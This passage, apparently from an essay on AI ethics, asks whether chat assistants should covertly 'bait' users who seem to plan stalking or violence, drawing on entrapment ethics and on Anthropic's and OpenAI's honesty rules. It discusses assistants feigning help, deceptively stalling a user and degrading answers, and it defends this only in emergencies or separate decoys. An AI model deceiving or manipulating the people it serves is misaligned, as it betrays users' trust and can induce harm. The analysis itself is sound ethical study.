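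On the self-defence model, the deception must also help to avert the threat. A system that draws out a plan and then only ends the conversation does little to avert it. According to the review, averting threats may not be the whole point of undercover work. Suppose Paul finds a computer that is logged in to all of the gang's bank accounts. He could wipe them and put the gang out of business at once, but he would probably wait until he had enough evidence to convict its members. The review therefore suggests that deception may depend more on the punishment a criminal deserves than on the threat he poses. That reasoning would support deception by the police more than by a private company, which has no authority to punish people for crimes.

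The University of Warwick's *Understanding the Ethics of Security and Policing*, which describes research by Nathan and Tom Sorell, distinguishes two kinds of sting. An officer who takes over the online identity of a child whom someone is already grooming continues a crime that began without the police, whereas an officer who invents a child may cultivate the suspect's interest and produce an offence that would not otherwise have happened. A user who has already sent his former partner threats is closer to the groomer with a real victim. The angry user has only asked a question, so bait could easily produce the intention it was meant to detect.

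Nathan prefers his account to the "dirty hands" view, which holds that undercover officers must do wrong for a good cause. He worries that officers who accept that view will become more secretive. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024), in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, reply that an act can have bad aspects without being wrong overall, and that police can acknowledge this about both entrapment and ordinary arrests. Nathan's worry seems stronger for an AI provider than for the police, because a company whose bait works only if users don't know about it has a strong reason not to discuss the bait's bad aspects in public.

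### When people confide in the deceiver

Most of these arguments were developed for undercover officers posing as customers or accomplices. Someone who buys drugs from a stranger expects the stranger to act in his own interest. People go to an assistant for help, and some tell it things they have told nobody else.

After *Tarasoff*, therapists may have to break a confidence to prevent violence, but they are not entitled to encourage the patient first to make the warning more detailed. Similarly, an AI provider can tell users that it may report serious threats, and then report them, without pretending to take their side.

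Deception is especially risky when the user is distressed. He may be testing how an ugly thought sounds, or hoping that someone will object. If the assistant replies with bait, it loses the chance to object, suggest that he call a friend, or tell him where to find urgent help. He may also be a greater danger to himself than to his former partner. Louis Conradt, for example, killed himself during a sting.

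Scale also matters. *Policing Entrapment* describes control over the nature, frequency and timing of an inducement as the power "to make criminals out of ordinary, but fallible, people". A detective has that power over a few suspects, while an AI provider has it over everyone who uses its assistant. One badly chosen instruction can affect all of those users on the same day.

Baiting harms innocent users even if the assistant never baits them. Once people know that an assistant may play along to collect evidence, they have reason to mistrust it when it is sincere. A woman who wants to protect herself by learning how abusive men track their partners might decide not to ask, and so might a man who wants his violent thoughts to stop. Users would also have reason to mistrust neutral questions, because they couldn't tell from "Why do you need the address?" whether the provider wants to help them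 or build a case.

How many people would hold back is unknown. In the service with a million users, if just 1% became less candid, that would be 10,000 people, a hundred times the number of malicious users. The provider could also lose warnings that it now gets without effort. Darren Zhou, for example, might have written less to an assistant he suspected of working for the police.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules imply

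*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its section on honesty does not mention baiting, but it is hard to see how bait could comply with it. The section says Claude should never create false impressions in a user's mind, whether by "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature" or other means. The remark that there are ways to trace someone who has moved is technically true, but it misleads by implying that help is coming.

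The section also rules out hidden agendas and persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. Honesty is not one of the constitution's hard constraints, or absolute rules, but Askell and colleagues want it to work almost like one. They argue that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others, and this reason applies directly to bait.

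Claude may decline to help without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining. It should not give a deliberately poor answer and imply that this is its best. The response filter in the Active Honeypot Guardrail does something close to this when it leaves an attacker thinking they have a partial answer.

These rules also limit the companies that build products on Claude. A company can give Claude another name, restrict its topics or tell it to keep certain information private. It may not use Claude against users' basic interests or have it deceive users in ways that could harm them. A company that told a Claude-based assistant to bait angry customers would probably break these rules.

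The constitution leaves some room, however. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. Its honesty rules apply only to Claude's own sincere assertions, so if a detective asked Claude to draft messages for a decoy, the rules on avoiding harm would determine whether Claude should help. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is imperfect and Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

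In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. This covers every deployment, including products that other companies build. A single mild hint might not count as manipulation, but tailoring encouragement to thousands of suspects probably would.

OpenAI's promise to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow it but does not require them to. A business using an OpenAI model could therefore keep its bait instructions secret without breaking that promise, though it would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

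The Model Spec also bars the assistant from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. An assistant that decided on its own to trap a suspected stalker would break this rule. The rule less clearly forbids baiting that OpenAI itself orders, since the assistant would then be following instructions rather than acting on its own initiative. None of these provisions mentions baiting, and adding a sentence about it to each document would settle most of the remaining doubt.

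### What an assistant can do instead

A provider that doesn't bait the angry user can still respond to him in several ways. The table compares these responses with baiting by whether they deceive him, whether they encourage him, and what the provider learns.

| Response | Deception | Encouragement | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that mentions a lawful route | None | None | Only how he reacts |
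| Neutral question | None, if his answer can change the reply | Little or none | The reason he gives, which may be false |
| Warning | None | None, and it may put him off | Whether he persists once he knows the risks |
| Temporary pause | None, if the provider explains it | None | Nothing until he returns |
| Suspension of the account | None, if the provider explains it | None | Nothing more, unless it recognises him in a new account |
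| Human review | None, if users know that staff may read chats | None | A person's judgment of what he has already written |
| Referral to the police | None, if the provider publishes its policy | None | Perhaps what the police find |
| Bait | Yes | From slight to strong | A plan that the bait may have shaped |

Bait may draw more admissions than a neutral question, but the extra ones are likely to be the least reliable. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a former partner's address, and ten of them plan to stalk her. Suppose also, as in an earlier example, that a neutral question leads 60% of people with a plan, and 3% of the rest, to write that they will wait outside her door, and that persistent bait raises those shares to 80% and 16%.

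The question would then flag six of the ten planners, along with about 30 other people. The bait would flag eight planners and about 158 others. To find two more planners, the provider's reviewers would have to review almost 130 more people who had no plan before the conversation. These rates are invented, and a provider would have to measure its own, but a small gain in detection can easily come with a large increase in false leads.

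A good refusal can help nearly everyone who sends a given message. For example, a refusal that mentions the lawful way to serve papers solves a process server's problem without helping a stalker.

Warnings may be more useful than people usually think. The assistant could tell the user that his former partner may have moved to get away from him, that turning up at her home could be a crime, and that staff may read conversations about harming people and may contact the police. He might stop writing, and the provider would then learn less. But if he went on to describe an attack after such a warning, nobody could say the assistant had coaxed it out of him, and his message would be better evidence.

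A temporary pause gives the user time to calm down without using pretence to keep him occupied, as baiting would. It also cuts him off from a source of support, so the provider should first show him where to get urgent help. Suspension cuts him off for longer and encourages him to go elsewhere or open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

Human review is the most useful of these measures when a message is alarming but unclear, though it is slower and more expensive than an automated reply and intrudes on the privacy of people whose chats turn out to be harmless. A reviewer can read the whole conversation and notice that the user is writing a novel, or that he has mentioned his former partner's new workplace three times this week. Referral should normally come after review, because a mistaken report can bring armed police to someone's door.

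The measures work best together, and none requires anyone to pretend to be on the angry user's side. The assistant might refuse his first request, mention the lawful route and ask what he needs. If he answers that he will wait outside her door, it could warn him and send the conversation to a reviewer. If he then names a day and says he has a weapon, the reviewer could call the police.

### When might bait be justified?

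Deceiving a user is easiest to defend in an emergency. Suppose a user writes, unprompted, that he is parked outside his former partner's building with a gun and wants to know which flat is hers. Staff send the police, and the assistant keeps him typing by implying that it is still looking. Nathan's account would support the deception, because he has made himself a threat and nobody has encouraged him to attack. An opponent could still say that an honest conversation might have held his attention just as well, and that he might act sooner if he realised the assistant was stalling. Claude's constitution might forbid the deception even in this case.

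None of the baiting systems built into assistants works like this. To justify bait in less urgent cases, a defender would first need strong evidence of a plan from messages the user wrote before the bait. But a reviewer can already act on strong evidence. Bait adds the most information when the evidence is weak, which is also when the user is most likely to be innocent.

The defender would also have to show that honest methods had failed or would fail. That requires comparing bait with a neutral question, which the published tests of the Active Honeypot Guardrail and HoneyTrap do not do. A provider could run the comparison on simulated users at little risk, but the results would not show how real users would respond to encouragement.

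Limiting bait to the gravest harms, such as mass killings or attacks on children, would make the deception more proportionate. But fewer people plan such harms, so unless the classifier also improved, an even larger share of the people baited would be innocent, including novelists, researchers and worried parents. If bait makes some people more likely to act, the additional attacks would also be of the most serious kind.

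A provider might promise that its bait will only hint and never encourage. The assistant would then side less with the user's plan, but Hill, McLeod and Tanyi count heavy hints as encouragement. The promise is also hard to keep when a model writes each message. Someone would have to check the messages before users saw them, as the researchers who built LURE did, and that would be hard on a large service.

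Another condition is that somebody must be ready to stop the user if he acts. A provider would need to know who and where he is, and that the police would respond in time. It could rarely be sure of either before sending the bait.

The provider could also ask for consent. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi think a police officer can give up the right not to be entrapped as a condition of the job, since corruption is a constant danger in policing, though even then they would keep entrapment as a last resort. By analogy, an assistant's terms of use could say that it may deceive people who appear to be planning a crime. But an officer accepts a particular risk in return for a position of power, while most users click through the terms without reading them. Some dangerous users would read them, and would then be careful what they wrote.

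Finally, a provider could keep bait out of its ordinary assistant and use it only in a separate decoy, such as a chatbot advertised to fraudsters. Few people would go there to confide in a helper, so the damage to trust would be much smaller, and more of the visitors would already have criminal plans. This version of baiting survives most of the moral objections, though it still needs outside approval and a way to protect potential victims. It also wouldn't address the angry user, who would have no reason to visit the decoy and would still ask his ordinary assistant for her address.
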